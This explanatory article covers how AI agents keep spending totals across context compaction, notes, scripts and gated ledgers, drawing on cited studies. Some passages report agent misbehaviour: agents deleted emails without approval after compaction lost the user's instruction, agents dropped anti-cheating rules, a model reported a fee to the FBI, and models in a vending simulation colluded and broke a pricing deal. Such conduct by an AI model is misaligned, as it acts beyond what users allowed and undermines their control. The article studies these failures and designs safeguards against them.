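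Until the agent finds out whether the refund that timed out went through, it can only give the total as a range. In the refund example, the total just after the timeout is $180 or $270. If the agent then repeats the refund without a key and pays the fourth, the total is $360 or $450. The last $90 refund could bring it to $540, so the agent should ask for approval before paying it. If both attempts use the same key and the service recognizes it, the two attempts can produce only one payment between them. The total before the last refund is then exactly $360, and the agent can pay that refund without asking.

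## What summarizing the history does to a total

An agent may have an exact record of which refunds went through and still lose the total later, when compaction replaces the old messages with a shorter text. Any total that relied on those messages then depends on what the shorter text contains. The evidence on what gets lost comes from worked examples, a proof and controlled tests, not from logs of real refunds or deletions.

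### How compaction works

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most agent programs compact the history when it fills 90 to 95% of the context window. Others compact sooner, and *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists one that does so at half the limit. Compaction has to start early enough to leave room for the model's next reply. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (VG and PS, 2026) describes a system with a window of 49,429 tokens. Reserving 4,096 for the reply and 512 as a margin left 44,821 for input, and the software compacted at half of that.

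Some programs begin by clearing old tool results. The version that Salle and colleagues tested keeps the name and values of each old tool call but replaces the result with a placeholder. A refund agent would still see that it had requested a $90 refund for order 7731, but not whether the payment had succeeded.

The software usually sends the whole history to a model with a fixed request to summarize it, then replaces the history with the summary. Other software keeps selected messages instead. For example, OpenAI's Assistants API has a setting that keeps only a chosen number of the latest messages.

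Programs differ in what they keep word for word. In the default method that Salle and colleagues tested, the new context holds only the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue. The software in *Avalon-M1* (2026) also keeps the most recent rounds in full, and never separates a tool call from its result. The request for a summary may also tell the model to copy certain details exactly. One that *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reproduces lists identifiers such as file paths, dates and times, but not amounts of money.

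When the context fills up again, most agents summarize the first summary together with the newer messages, because going back to the full history each time would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that writing a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Codex shows users a warning that "multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate." When Salle and colleagues triggered compaction at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run.

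### Omitted, vague and doubled figures

Suppose an agent can refund up to $500 a day, and its software compacts the history after the third $90 refund. The summary includes the fact that Ames and Baker received refunds, but not the amounts. The agent then pays a fourth and a fifth refund. Only those two amounts are in its history, so it calculates a total of $180 when the true total is $450. If nothing corrects the error, the agent will pay three more refunds before it stops, bringing the true total to $720.

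A vague figure can do similar damage. Suppose the history is compacted after the fifth refund and the summary gives the total as "about $400". The agent pays a sixth refund because it appears to bring the total to $490, but the true total is now $540. In this example, the sixth refund goes through only if the summary understates the total by at least $40.

The last failure is double counting, which can happen when a message kept in full describes a payment already included in the summary's total. Suppose the agent has paid four refunds totaling $360. The summary includes "$360 refunded so far", and the full confirmation of the fourth refund, for $90, follows it. If the model adds that $90 to the $360, it gets $450 and asks for approval that the fifth refund doesn't need.

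The opposite mistake is more dangerous. This time the summary covers only the first three refunds and says "$270 refunded so far", with the fourth again below it. If the model assumes that the $270 includes the fourth refund, it will calculate a total of $360 after the fifth and $450 after the sixth, and pay both. In both cases, a total is followed by one refund, with no indication of whether the total already includes it.

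Naming the last order counted would make clear which refunds the total includes, for example "$270, up to and including order 7731". VG and PS solve the problem in software. Their system records the last item each summary covers and shows the model only the items after it, so every refund is either covered by the summary or shown to the model, but not both. This works even if the agent makes a payment while another process is still writing the summary.

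Without such a line, the next compaction can make the mistake permanent. A summarizer given "$360" and the fourth confirmation may write "$450", and the agent will carry that error forward with no confirmations left in its context to check the total against.

### Compaction as a one-way message

Tirmazi and colleagues prove that compaction is equivalent to a standard problem in the theory of communication. In that problem, Alice has read the whole history and can send Bob one message of at most B bits. Bob then receives a question about the history and must answer it from the message alone. Alice is the summarizer, and Bob is the model that later reads the summary.

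The theorem is that the smallest summary that can answer a set of questions with error at most ε is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets Bob answer them with the same error bound. This holds because both problems consist of the same two functions, one that turns a history into a message and one that turns a message and a question into an answer. Any compaction method is therefore also a strategy for Alice and Bob with the same length and errors, and vice versa. Known results about the length of such messages therefore apply to summaries.

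*KVMEM* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an argument for why such limits exist. If two histories lead to the same summary, a model that sees only the summary can't tell them apart, so if their correct answers differ, it will get at least one wrong. Avoiding all errors therefore requires at least as many possible summaries as there are answers to distinguish.

A running total takes very little space to store. If an agent has paid 15,000 refunds of up to $1,000 each, the total is between zero and 1.5 billion cents. Four bytes are enough to store it to the cent, since 31 bits can distinguish about 2.1 billion values.

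Remembering which orders the agent refunded takes far more space. One compact method is a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. To record an order, software uses fixed formulas to turn the order number into several positions in the row, and sets those bits to 1. To look up an order, it checks the same positions. If any bit is 0, the order was never recorded. If all are 1, it probably was, but other orders may have set those bits, so the filter sometimes gives a false positive. For N orders and a false-positive rate of ε, it needs about 1.44 · N · log₂(1/ε) bits.

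| Question about 15,000 refunds | What the summary has to hold | Size |
|---|---|---|
| How many were there? | One count | 14 bits |
| What do they add up to? | One sum, to the cent | 31 bits |
| Was this order among them, with 1% false reports? | A Bloom filter | About 18 kilobytes |
| Was this order among them, with no errors? | The exact set of 8-digit order numbers | At least 24 kilobytes |

If an agent's summary keeps only the total refunded, the agent can stay within its spending limit, but it can't tell whether it has already refunded a particular order and may pay the same customer twice.

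Tirmazi and colleagues point out that the bound concerns information, not computation. A summary has room for the sum, but the model writing it still has to know the sum. If the latest messages include a running total, the model can copy it. If they don't, it has to add up 15,000 scattered amounts while writing the summary, and models do this kind of recount badly. The history may disappear straight afterwards, so the model may not be able to correct a wrong total later.

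The information a summary must keep also depends on which total the agent will need later. A limit that resets at midnight requires one figure, but a rolling 24-hour limit is harder to track because each refund drops out of the total at a different time. A summary that gives only "$450 in the last 24 hours" is out of date as soon as the first of those refunds is a day old. To stay correct, it has to list the refunds with their times, or at least give a subtotal for each short interval.

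### Which totals can be merged

Suppose one summary covers the first three refunds in the example log (to Ames, Baker and Ames again) and another covers the last two (to Cole and Baker). The first summary gives a sum of $270 and the second gives $180, for a total of $450. The counts, 3 and 2, can be added in the same way to get 5. Neither calculation requires the original messages, as long as no refund appears in both summaries.

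Each summary also reports two distinct customers. Adding these gives four, but the right answer is three, because Baker is in both. From the figures alone, the answer could be two, three or four, so the summaries have to include the names.

No single number can replace the list of names if an agent must keep an exact count of distinct customers. Suppose a short summary let the agent keep that count as new refunds came in. Anyone could then use the summary to check whether Baker had already received a refund, by adding an imaginary refund to Baker and seeing whether the count went up. The summary would therefore answer the question in the table that requires a large summary, so it must be at least as large as the smallest summary that can answer that question.

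A duplicate is easier to spot in a list of names than in a sum. If Cole's $90 refund appears both in the summary and in a message kept below it, the list harmlessly includes Cole's name twice, but the sum is $90 too high with no sign of why. A summary that listed each refund's unique number and amount would protect the sum too, but it would get longer with each refund.

### A test of Anthropic's compaction service

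Tirmazi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's compaction service for developers against the theoretical limit, using Claude Opus 4.8. They placed 15,000 web addresses in the context, about 500,000 tokens, and asked for a summary that would help answer only one kind of question, whether a given address was on the list. After compaction they asked 200 such questions, half of them about addresses on the list, and repeated the test with three different samples.

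The model was wrong 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been wrong 50% of the time. In a control that kept the full list in the context, the model got the same questions wrong only 2% of the time. So the model could read the list well enough, and compaction had destroyed the information.

The summaries were about 14 kilobits long. A Bloom filter of that size would have been wrong about a third of the time. The model instead described the list in general terms, mentioning topics such as fake PayPal pages and Canadian hockey, and wrote that it would judge each address by whether it seemed to fit. If it summarized a refund log the same way, it might write that the agent had paid many small refunds for late parcels. That would be true, but the agent couldn't use it to check the total against a limit.

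The test shows that telling a model what it will be asked isn't enough when it has no practical way to write down the answer. It covers one service on one day, with a demanding question. The result doesn't mean that the service would lose a total, because the summaries had more than 400 times the space a 31-bit sum needs.

### Lost rules

To enforce a limit after compaction, the agent needs the limit as well as the total. Instructions of this kind often disappear.

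In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete from a simulated inbox, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a scripted message to carry on, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of these, the summary had left out the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell to 13.

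A larger set of tests, ConPACT, inserts instructions into conversations of about 100,000 tokens and checks whether the summaries keep them. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the instructions. Summaries of shorter histories kept much more, about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one set of conversations.

Salle and colleagues found smaller losses. In one of their benchmarks, agents rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The difference from ConPACT isn't surprising, because Salle and colleagues tested stronger models and their rules were part of the task description. Many of ConPACT's instructions appear in a series of unrelated conversations, with fewer signs that they matter.

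The agents' scores barely fell. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, starting compaction at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no measurable difference. Salle and colleagues explain that the agents' work was saved in files, which they could read again, while the rules existed only in the context. If an agent can query the payment system, it can recover a running total much as it would reread a file. But a total that exists only in the conversation can be lost as easily as the rules, and the agent may go on working just as well without it.

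### Lost progress and lost numbers

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stopped agents partway through 200 tasks that they had solved in all three attempts. Each of twelve models summarized the history in about a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary, with no more actions than the successful run had needed. It completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve.

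Compaction may not explain all of that drop, since an agent that solves a task three times may fail on the fourth, and the tight limit on actions turns small detours into failures. But the pattern across tasks is hard to explain in other ways. In web research, where the findings existed only in the context, success fell from 52.9% when compaction came a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it came three-quarters through. In programming, where the edits were already in the files, success rose between the same two points, from 64.0% to 86.1%.

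When a summary left something out, agents often repeated work until they ran out of actions. Repeating a web search only wastes time, but a refund agent that repeats its work pays customers again. Summaries also presented tentative findings as settled. If the third refund timed out, a summary with the entry "third refund failed" or "third refund paid" hides the fact that the outcome is unknown.

The most direct test of how summarizing affects recall of numbers is Zahn and Chana's *Facts as First-Class Objects* (2026). They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 7,000 made-up drug measurements, and it almost always found the one they asked for when all of them were in context. They then had it compress 2,000 of the measurements from 111,000 characters to about 3,000. Afterwards it answered 40% of questions correctly. Its answer to the other 60% was that it no longer had the information, so it never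 gave a wrong number.

With only 20 questions, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. It is probably near the top of that range or above it, because a summary that held 40% of the facts would have had fewer than four characters for each, too few for a drug, a target and a value. The honest answers are encouraging, but a model may not answer as honestly about totals, because it can still add up the refunds it sees after losing part of a total, whereas it has nothing to report after losing a measurement.

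Repeated compaction makes the losses worse. Zahn and Chana also placed 20 project decisions in a long conversation, several of them numbers, such as a limit of 7 retries instead of the usual 3. After one, two and three rounds of summarizing, the model could still state 91%, 62% and 46% of the decisions. Each round also shrank the text further, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more rounds from the effect of more compression. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) proposes plotting errors against the number of compactions, and predicts that errors will grow faster than linearly when the originals are gone.

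The risk of error compounds with each compaction, as it does with each addition. If a total had a 99% chance of surviving each compaction intact, it would have about a 75% chance of surviving 28. At 90%, it would be about 5%. These rates are hypothetical, because none of the studies above measured how often a running total survives.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, come closest to measuring how summarizing the history affects a total. They tested models on 2,496 questions about 208 recorded agent histories, some of which ask how often an agent did something. Qwen3-32B answered 65.0% correctly when given as much of the history as would fit in its context, and 36.1% when given a summary that the software updated as the history grew.

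Those figures cover all types of question, and Yang and colleagues don't report separate results for counting questions answered from the summary. They do show that the model can miscount even without a summary. In a test where it could see every event, it counted correctly in all histories with 14 relevant events, but in only 80% of those with 53. A summary written by such a model could therefore contain a wrong count even if compaction had lost nothing.

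No experiment has yet combined the two. Such an experiment would have an agent pay refunds of different sizes while doing other work, force a known number of compactions, and compare the agent's reported total with the payment record after each one.

### Better prompts, larger windows and pinned fields

Many of these losses arguably come from careless summaries. A developer who cares about a total can add one line to the prompt asking for the summary to include it.

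The evidence on better prompts is mixed. When Wang and colleagues asked specifically for the user's instructions, the summaries kept more of them, but still less than 40% in ordinary chat conversations. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) found that models largely ignore instructions about summary length. Asking for one named figure is simpler than either of these requests and would probably work much better, at least when a recent message already states the total. But a prompt can't ensure that the model adds correctly.

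Larger windows postpone the problem. An agent that pays five refunds in a window of a million tokens may never need compaction at all. For longer tasks, though, avoiding compaction to protect a total has drawbacks, because the agent must recount from a very long text and a crowded context causes other problems. VG and PS tested a 27-billion-parameter model on programming tasks, and in long sessions compaction raised its success rate from 41% to 53%. Without compaction, the model often used up the rest of its window on reasoning. They were testing their own company's product, the margin of error on the improvement runs from about 2 to 23 points, and the benefit disappeared when sessions had a 45-minute limit.

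A related approach is to summarize the history but keep the original messages available. In the system that *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) describes, the model chooses which part of its history to summarize and can later retrieve the archived messages by tag. This helps only if the model detects that something is missing and then retrieves all of the refunds. Chai and colleagues' system retrieves the parts of the history that seem most relevant to the current step, which suits a question about one order better than a sum over every order.

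The most promising of these remedies is the pinned field, a piece of text that the software keeps apart from the summary and adds back unchanged after every compaction. Wang and colleagues pinned users' instructions, which a separate model picked out of the conversation, and more than 90% survived. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends restoring measured facts word for word, and testing this by running a deliberately bad summarizer three times in a row.

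Checking the summary's numbers against the history is a weaker safeguard for totals. VG and PS's software removes from a summary any number that doesn't appear in the original messages. If the agent has paid five refunds and no message has yet stated their sum, a check like this could delete a correct "$450", while an outdated "$360" from an earlier message would pass.

A pinned entry such as "5 refunds, $450.00 since midnight UTC, up to order 7731" would prevent all three failures in the $90 example, because the figure is present, exact and marked with the last refund it includes. But the software preserves whatever it receives, so if the model forgot to add the fourth refund, the entry would show $360.00 after every later compaction.

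## Notes and code that the model uses to keep a total

A pinned entry can carry a total through every compaction. That total often comes from the model, which either keeps notes as it works or writes a program to add up the records. Both methods help only if the model uses them. The evidence on how well they work comes from a simulated business, programming tasks and tests on large collections of text, not from logs of real refunds or deletions.

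### Scratchpads

In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye and colleagues trained language models to write out intermediate steps before answering problems such as adding long numbers and predicting what a short program would print. They called this text a scratchpad, and it made the models much more accurate. Models now routinely write out such steps in their reasoning modes.

A scratchpad helps by changing the task. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a shopping list, which lets a shopper recognize the items instead of recalling them, without improving the shopper's memory. Similarly, a refund agent with "$360 so far" in its notes can add the next refund to that figure instead of recounting the earlier ones.

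The scratchpad has to last until the model needs it, though. Some software deletes the model's reasoning after every turn, as happened with the Qwen3 models in the dictionary task. A partial total kept only in that reasoning is lost before the next refund, so the model has to write it somewhere that won't be deleted.

### Three ways to write a total down

After the fourth refund, the agent could write "total so far: $360" in its reply, where the figure stays until compaction removes it. It could also save the figure outside the context, in a notes file or a key-value store (a small database that holds one value under each name, such as "refunds_today"). Or it could save a list with one line per refund, giving the order number, customer, amount and time, and add up the amounts when it needs the total.

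If the agent overlooks the third refund, its stated or saved total after five refunds is $360 instead of $450. The figure alone doesn't show that it is wrong, and even someone who knows that $450 left the account can't tell from it whether the agent missed a refund, misread an amount or added incorrectly. With the list, they can compare its four lines with the payment system's five to see which order number is missing, and they can redo the addition.

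That is why only the list supports an audit. The original confirmations may still be visible above a total, and the model could recount from them, but the audit would then rely on the confirmations rather than the total. The list can also be used to find, for example, how many customers received refunds or how much the agent paid in the last 24 hours.

An audit of the model's list can catch a repeated line or a wrong sum, but finding an omission requires comparing the list with a record that the model didn't write.

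### How notes go wrong

If an agent's software crashes after it pays a $90 refund but before it writes the note, its total will be $90 too low when it resumes. If it writes the note first and the payment then fails, the total will be $90 too high. A more careful agent would write "about to refund order 7731, $90", make the payment and then mark the note as confirmed. After a crash, it could check any payment whose note is unconfirmed.

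Agents can also write a note twice, for example when the first attempt to save it times out. If a $90 refund raises the total from $360 to $450, an agent that saves the new total twice still has $450, but one that adds $90 to the saved total twice ends up with $540. If the agent keeps a list of refunds instead, the repeated line is easy to spot as long as each refund has its own number.

A note that was correct when written can be out of date by the time the agent reads it. Suppose two sessions of the same agent both read a total of $360 from a note, each pay a $90 refund, and each save $450 as the new total. The true total is $540. If each session had instead added its refund as a line in a shared list, the list would add up to $540.

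Finally, the agent may pay the next refund without reading its notes at all, in which case their accuracy makes no difference.

### Notes in a simulated vending business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on running a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It ordered products by email, had them put in the machine, set prices and collected the cash. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens, but the model's input at each step included only the most recent 30,000. To compensate, the agent could keep notes in a scratchpad, a key-value store and a vector database, which finds saved texts by similarity of meaning. None of the three had a set size limit.

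Each model made five runs, and one person did the task once, for five hours. The score was net worth at the end, which counted cash and unsold stock:

| Operator | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |

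Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of sales and stock to the scratchpad every day and never retrieved one, but Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summaries may have helped it reason. The model took 51 simulated days on average to fill its 30,000-token context window, so recent summaries were probably still visible there. In effect, the model kept its totals in the visible text and gained nothing from saving copies.

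In its best run, the model tracked how many units of each product remained and how fast they sold, and identified that sales rose at weekends. But when the machine ran low, the model ordered more from suppliers instead of using the products already in storage. It acted on the stock in the machine alone when it needed the total across the machine and storage.

Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't check a total that it could have looked up with one tool call. In one run, it wrote that it was down to its "last few dollars" when it still had about half of its starting money.

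The most common failure began when agents tried and failed to restock with goods that hadn't arrived. Suppliers confirmed each order with an expected delivery date, and agents assumed on the morning of that date that the goods were there, but deliveries often came later in the day. Many agents never recovered, although waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. A refund agent makes the same mistake if it counts a refund as paid because its notes contain a plan to pay it.

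Backlund and Petersson also varied how much text the model could see, using GPT-4o mini with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents that could see more did worse. If agents took notes to make up for what they could no longer see, those with 10,000 tokens should have used the memory tools most, but memory tool use did not differ significantly between the settings. This is weak evidence about current models, because the test used one small model with five runs per setting and the results were very uneven. Across nine models, the day the window filled and the day sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.17, so running out of visible space didn't explain the breakdowns either.

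### Why the final balance is a poor test of tracking

Andon Labs, which made the benchmark, has since made a harder version called Vending-Bench 2. According to the research organization Epoch AI, it simulates a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, and Epoch AI notes that the top models earn only a small fraction of that.

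In a related test, three models ran competing machines on the same street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Competition affects what a machine can earn, so this figure isn't comparable with scores from the single-machine version.

These balances don't measure how well a model keeps count, because they also depend on pricing. In the original benchmark, GPT-4o mini sold more units on average than the human but ended with a lower balance because it set its prices too low. In the competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, which changed what the machines earned.

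An agent can also fail completely even when its figures are correct. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the model treated its business as closed and reported the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. It put its losses at $24 and its remaining funds at $476. These add up to the $500 it started with, and $476 is also the lowest net worth in its five runs, so the balance it reported may well have been exact.

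A better test would compare the figures in an agent's notes with the simulator's records at the end of each day. Backlund and Petersson report no such comparison.

### Notes that reach the model and go unused

Even when a note reaches the context, the model may not act on it. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, measured how often this happens with three memory systems for programming agents. These systems store lessons from earlier work, then either insert them into the context or let the agent search for them. An agent using GPT-6 Luna attempted 500 software problems four times under each of four configurations, for a total of 8,000 attempts. A second model read the trajectories and judged whether each delivered note was relevant, whether the agent already had the information, and whether the note affected the agent's later actions. It had to cite the steps that supported its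 judgement.

Depending on the system, the agent made no visible use of 51% to 80% of the relevant notes, meaning it didn't act on them, mention them or open a fuller version. Between 48% and 90% of these unused notes contained information the agent couldn't already see. Success rates stayed within 0.4 percentage points of those without memory, while costs rose by 9% to 293%.

Of the 714 notes that the agent acted on, 421 clearly helped and 16 clearly did harm. In about half of these cases, the agent received the note in one step and first acted on it in a later one. That delay is harmless for a lesson about code, but a total that an agent read several steps ago may have changed by the time it makes a payment.

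These rates probably overstate how often an agent would ignore a running total. An agent may not need a programming tip even when it is relevant, but a refund agent near its limit needs the total to decide correctly. The judging model could also count only uses that left a trace. Most of the notes were irrelevant, which may have made the useful ones easy to miss. In Serval's experiment, the software put the correct count before every message, and the model did use it. A total in a fixed place with little else around it is therefore more likely to be used than one in a page of old lessons.

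### Letting a program do the adding

A model that can run code can write a short program to select the day's refunds from the records and sum their amounts, instead of adding them up itself. The same program works for 200 refunds or 200,000, and the records don't have to enter the model's context.

A model that reads 200 records itself may miss a few, and different ones each time. If it uses a program instead, the program will miss none unless its filter is wrong, in which case it will miss the same records on every run, and running it again won't reveal the problem.

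Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives an example similar to tracking a spending limit. A user asks which members of a team went over their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, the model would request the expenses of 20 people one by one, read more than 2,000 expense lines and add them up itself. With programmatic tool calling, it writes a script that requests the expenses, calculates each person's total and prints only the names and totals of those over budget. This reduces the text that reaches the model from 200 kilobytes to 1 kilobyte.

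The measured savings in tokens are larger than the gains in accuracy. In Anthropic's own tests, the method cut average token use by 37% on complex research tasks. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a public benchmark. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* reports 38% fewer input tokens on a project-management benchmark with no change in accuracy. On simulated customer service, where each turn needed only one or two calls, scores didn't change and costs rose by about 8%.

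These tests score whole tasks, so they don't show how much more often a program gets a total right. They do suggest that an agent that pays one refund per conversation gains little from writing a script to make the payment, but could gain a lot from writing one to recount the day's records.

### When a program can't tell which records count

A payment record usually has a field that marks it as a refund, and a program can filter on that field. But if the agent has to count the customers who complained about late parcels, there may be no such field, and something has to read each message. OOLONG poses this problem because its records come without their categories.

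Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, combine code with reading. Their software stores the document as a variable in a Python program and tells the main model only its length, its opening and how to access the rest. The model writes code that splits the document into pieces and calls a language model on each one. It then uses more code to combine the answers. On 50 OOLONG questions about documents of some 131,000 tokens, the scores were:

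| Method | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the document directly | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| Code alone | 36.0 | 43.5 |
| Code that can call a model on each piece | 56.0 | 48.0 |

Code helped GPT-5 only when the code could also call a model to read the pieces. Without those calls, the score fell from 44 to 36, although with 50 questions that drop could be chance. The calls went to the smaller GPT-5 mini, but the average cost per question still rose from $0.14 to $0.43.

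The method doesn't help every model. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) tried it with two other models on 20 shorter OOLONG documents. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 0% to 42.1%, but it had initially scored zero because it found answers and then failed to give them in the required format. Kimi K2 fell from 86.6% to 60.0%. In one of its failures, it returned the line of code that would have printed the count instead of the count. The exact figures are unreliable with so few questions and a single run, but a model that can already read a document well may lose accuracy when it also has to manage a program.

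The map tools in LCM, Ehrlich and Blackman's system, do part of this job for the main model. The main model supplies a file of records, one instruction to apply to each record, and the required answer format. The software then sends each record separately to a language model, checks the format of the answer, retries failures and saves the answers in a file. The main model doesn't have to write the loop or keep its place in it. It then writes a short script to count or sum the answers. For steps that need tools, a second version starts a full agent for each record.

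This system scored 74.8 on OOLONG with Claude Opus 4.6, averaged over documents of 8,000 to a million tokens. The same model scored 70.3 in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and about 46 without tools. The advantage over Claude Code appeared only in documents of 32,000 tokens or more, and it shrank to 2.3 points when Ehrlich and Blackman included runs where the model had recognized the test data.

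A score of 74.8 means that many answers were still wrong, even though a script did the final count. One likely reason is that the model misclassified some items. Suppose a log has 3,000 messages, 1,000 of which are complaints, and a model classifies each message correctly 99% of the time. On average it misses 10 complaints and wrongly includes 20 other messages, so a script that counts perfectly would still report about 1,010 complaints.

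The format check doesn't catch a wrong category in the right format. If a record keeps failing the check, the software eventually marks it as an error, and a script that counts only valid answers would leave it out.

### Choosing the right filter

Filtering by keyword is the simplest way to avoid thousands of model calls, but it often fails on ordinary prose. A search for "refund" finds "we can't refund this order" and misses "we've returned your money". In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), agents answer OOLONG's questions about transcripts of a role-playing show. For accuracy, their instructions forbid text-matching shortcuts and require them to print and read the text. Text matching makes more sense for payment records with a clear type and amount, because the model is more likely to make mistakes by reading them.

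Even with structured records, a script can compute the wrong total. The script in Anthropic's budget example adds up every expense line for the quarter and compares the sum with the travel limit, without checking that each line is for travel. This works if the expense tool returns only travel expenses, but if it also returned a laptop, the script would count the laptop as travel. Similarly, a refund script can use the wrong time zone for "today", include failed refunds, or stop after the first page of results.

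Code that makes payments could also repeat them by mistake. Anthropic warns that if a tool's result doesn't arrive within about four minutes, the running script gets a timeout error, and Claude typically retries the call. This is harmless when the call only requests expense records, but it could refund a customer twice.

The model can also run code and then do the final addition itself. In another of Anthropic's examples, a script prints the revenue from each of a company's top five customers, and Claude's reply gives their combined revenue as $167,500, a sum the script never calculated. The sum is correct, and five round numbers are easy to add, but it would have been safer to calculate it with one more line of code.

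Still, a mistake in a filter is easier to find than a mistake in a model's reading. A colleague can read the script, see that it never checks for travel, correct it, and run it again on the same records. The script can also print how many records it read, how many it left out, and the first and last order numbers, which would expose a missing page. But nothing in this arrangement forces the model to run the script before it pays the sixth refund.

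## Ledgers that software updates and checks

A model can't skip a check that runs inside the software that carries out its tool calls, the way it can skip a script or ignore a note. That software can record every payment in a ledger, add up the entries, and run a gate, which blocks any refund that would break the limit. The evidence on such systems comes from simulated customer service, scripted transfers that involve no language model, and small tests with paid calls to real models, not from logs of real refunds or deletions. One collection covers real incidents, but they involve agents that overspent on model calls.

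### One entry per event

A ledger for totals needs one entry per event, with an identifier, an amount, a status, a time and a scope. The scope is the store, customer or team whose limit the event counts towards. Suppose the $500 daily limit covers a company's UK store, and the ledger looks like this by early afternoon:

| Entry | Customer | Amount | Status | Time (UTC) | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
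| R-101 | Ames | $90 | Paid | 09:14 | UK store |
| R-102 | Baker | $90 | Paid | 10:02 | UK store |
| R-103 | Diaz | $90 | Failed | 10:40 | UK store |
| R-104 | Ames | $90 | Paid | 11:25 | UK store |
| R-105 | Evans | $60 | Paid | 11:31 | US store |
| R-106 | Cole | $90 | Paid | 13:08 | UK store |

Software calculates the total from the ledger's entries, since the ledger has no line for it. The software adds the amounts of the entries with the right scope, day and status, which here are four payments of $90 each, totaling $360. Adding every line would give $510, because that would include a failed payment and another store's refund.

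The same entries can produce different totals for different purposes. If someone reverses R-102, the net total falls to $270, but the total counted toward the $500 limit stays at $360. If the company later adds a limit of $200 per customer, the software can check it by running a new calculation on the existing records.

*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a small ledger of this kind for agents that pay for access to data. Each entry has an identifier, an amount, a time, a state and an idempotency key. Before each payment, the software adds up the day's completed payments and refuses the new one if it would bring the total above $100. In a test with 20 ordinary requests for $10 each, the agent made ten payments and the software blocked the other ten. With the limit switched off, all 20 went through. The payments were simulated, and the ledger ran on a single machine.

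### One refund from request to confirmation

At 14:20, the model requests a $90 refund to Baker for order 7731. The gate allows it if

P + R + x ≤ L

where P is the amount already paid, R is the amount reserved for payments in progress, x is the new refund and L is the limit. Here that is $360 + $0 + $90 = $450, which is under $500. The gate then writes a new entry, R-107, with the status "reserved", before any money moves.

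| Step | Status of R-107 | Paid | Reserved | Left under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model requests the refund | No entry yet | $360 | $0 | $140 |
| The gate approves it | Reserved | $360 | $90 | $50 |
| The software sends the payment | Sent | $360 | $90 | $50 |
| The payment system confirms it | Paid | $450 | $0 | $50 |

The software uses R-107 as the idempotency key, so a repeated request can't pay Baker twice if the payment system supports such keys. If the call times out, the software marks the entry "unknown" and keeps the $90 reserved. It releases the reservation only when the payment system confirms that the refund failed.

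After the confirmation, the software adds a line such as "5 refunds today, $450 paid, $50 left" to the model's context. If the model requests a sixth $90 refund anyway, the gate calculates $540, blocks the call and returns the reason. The gate doesn't use the model's own total, so this works even if the model lost a refund during compaction and counts only $360 paid.

The gate doesn't improve the model's other choices. If the model refunds $90 to the wrong customer instead of Baker, the refund still fits under the limit.

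### LedgerAgent

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested a system with a similar structure on customer-service tasks. The system's ledger stores records that the agent has looked up. When the agent reads an order, the software saves the result under a fixed address, such as "orders.1234", without using a language model. It adds all the saved records to the prompt before every model call, so the model doesn't have to search the conversation for them.

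Only successful reads update these records. This keeps unconfirmed changes out of the ledger, but after the agent changes an order, the ledger shows the old version until the agent reads the order again.

A gate compares each call that would change something with the saved records before the call runs. It can allow the call, return it to the model with a reason, or refuse it. In one task, a simulated customer returned a tablet and asked for the $989.70 refund on a credit card. The store's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card on file, and the customer had paid with a gift card. The gate removed the call, the customer agreed to use the gift card, and the second attempt went through.

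The gate has 28 such rules, which check, for example, whether an order belongs to the customer and whether it has arrived. None of the rules the paper describes compares a running total with a limit. In the tablet example, the software also adds the completed refund to a history of actions, but no rule adds up the entries. LedgerAgent therefore tests whether stored records and a gate help agents follow rules, not whether they keep totals correct.

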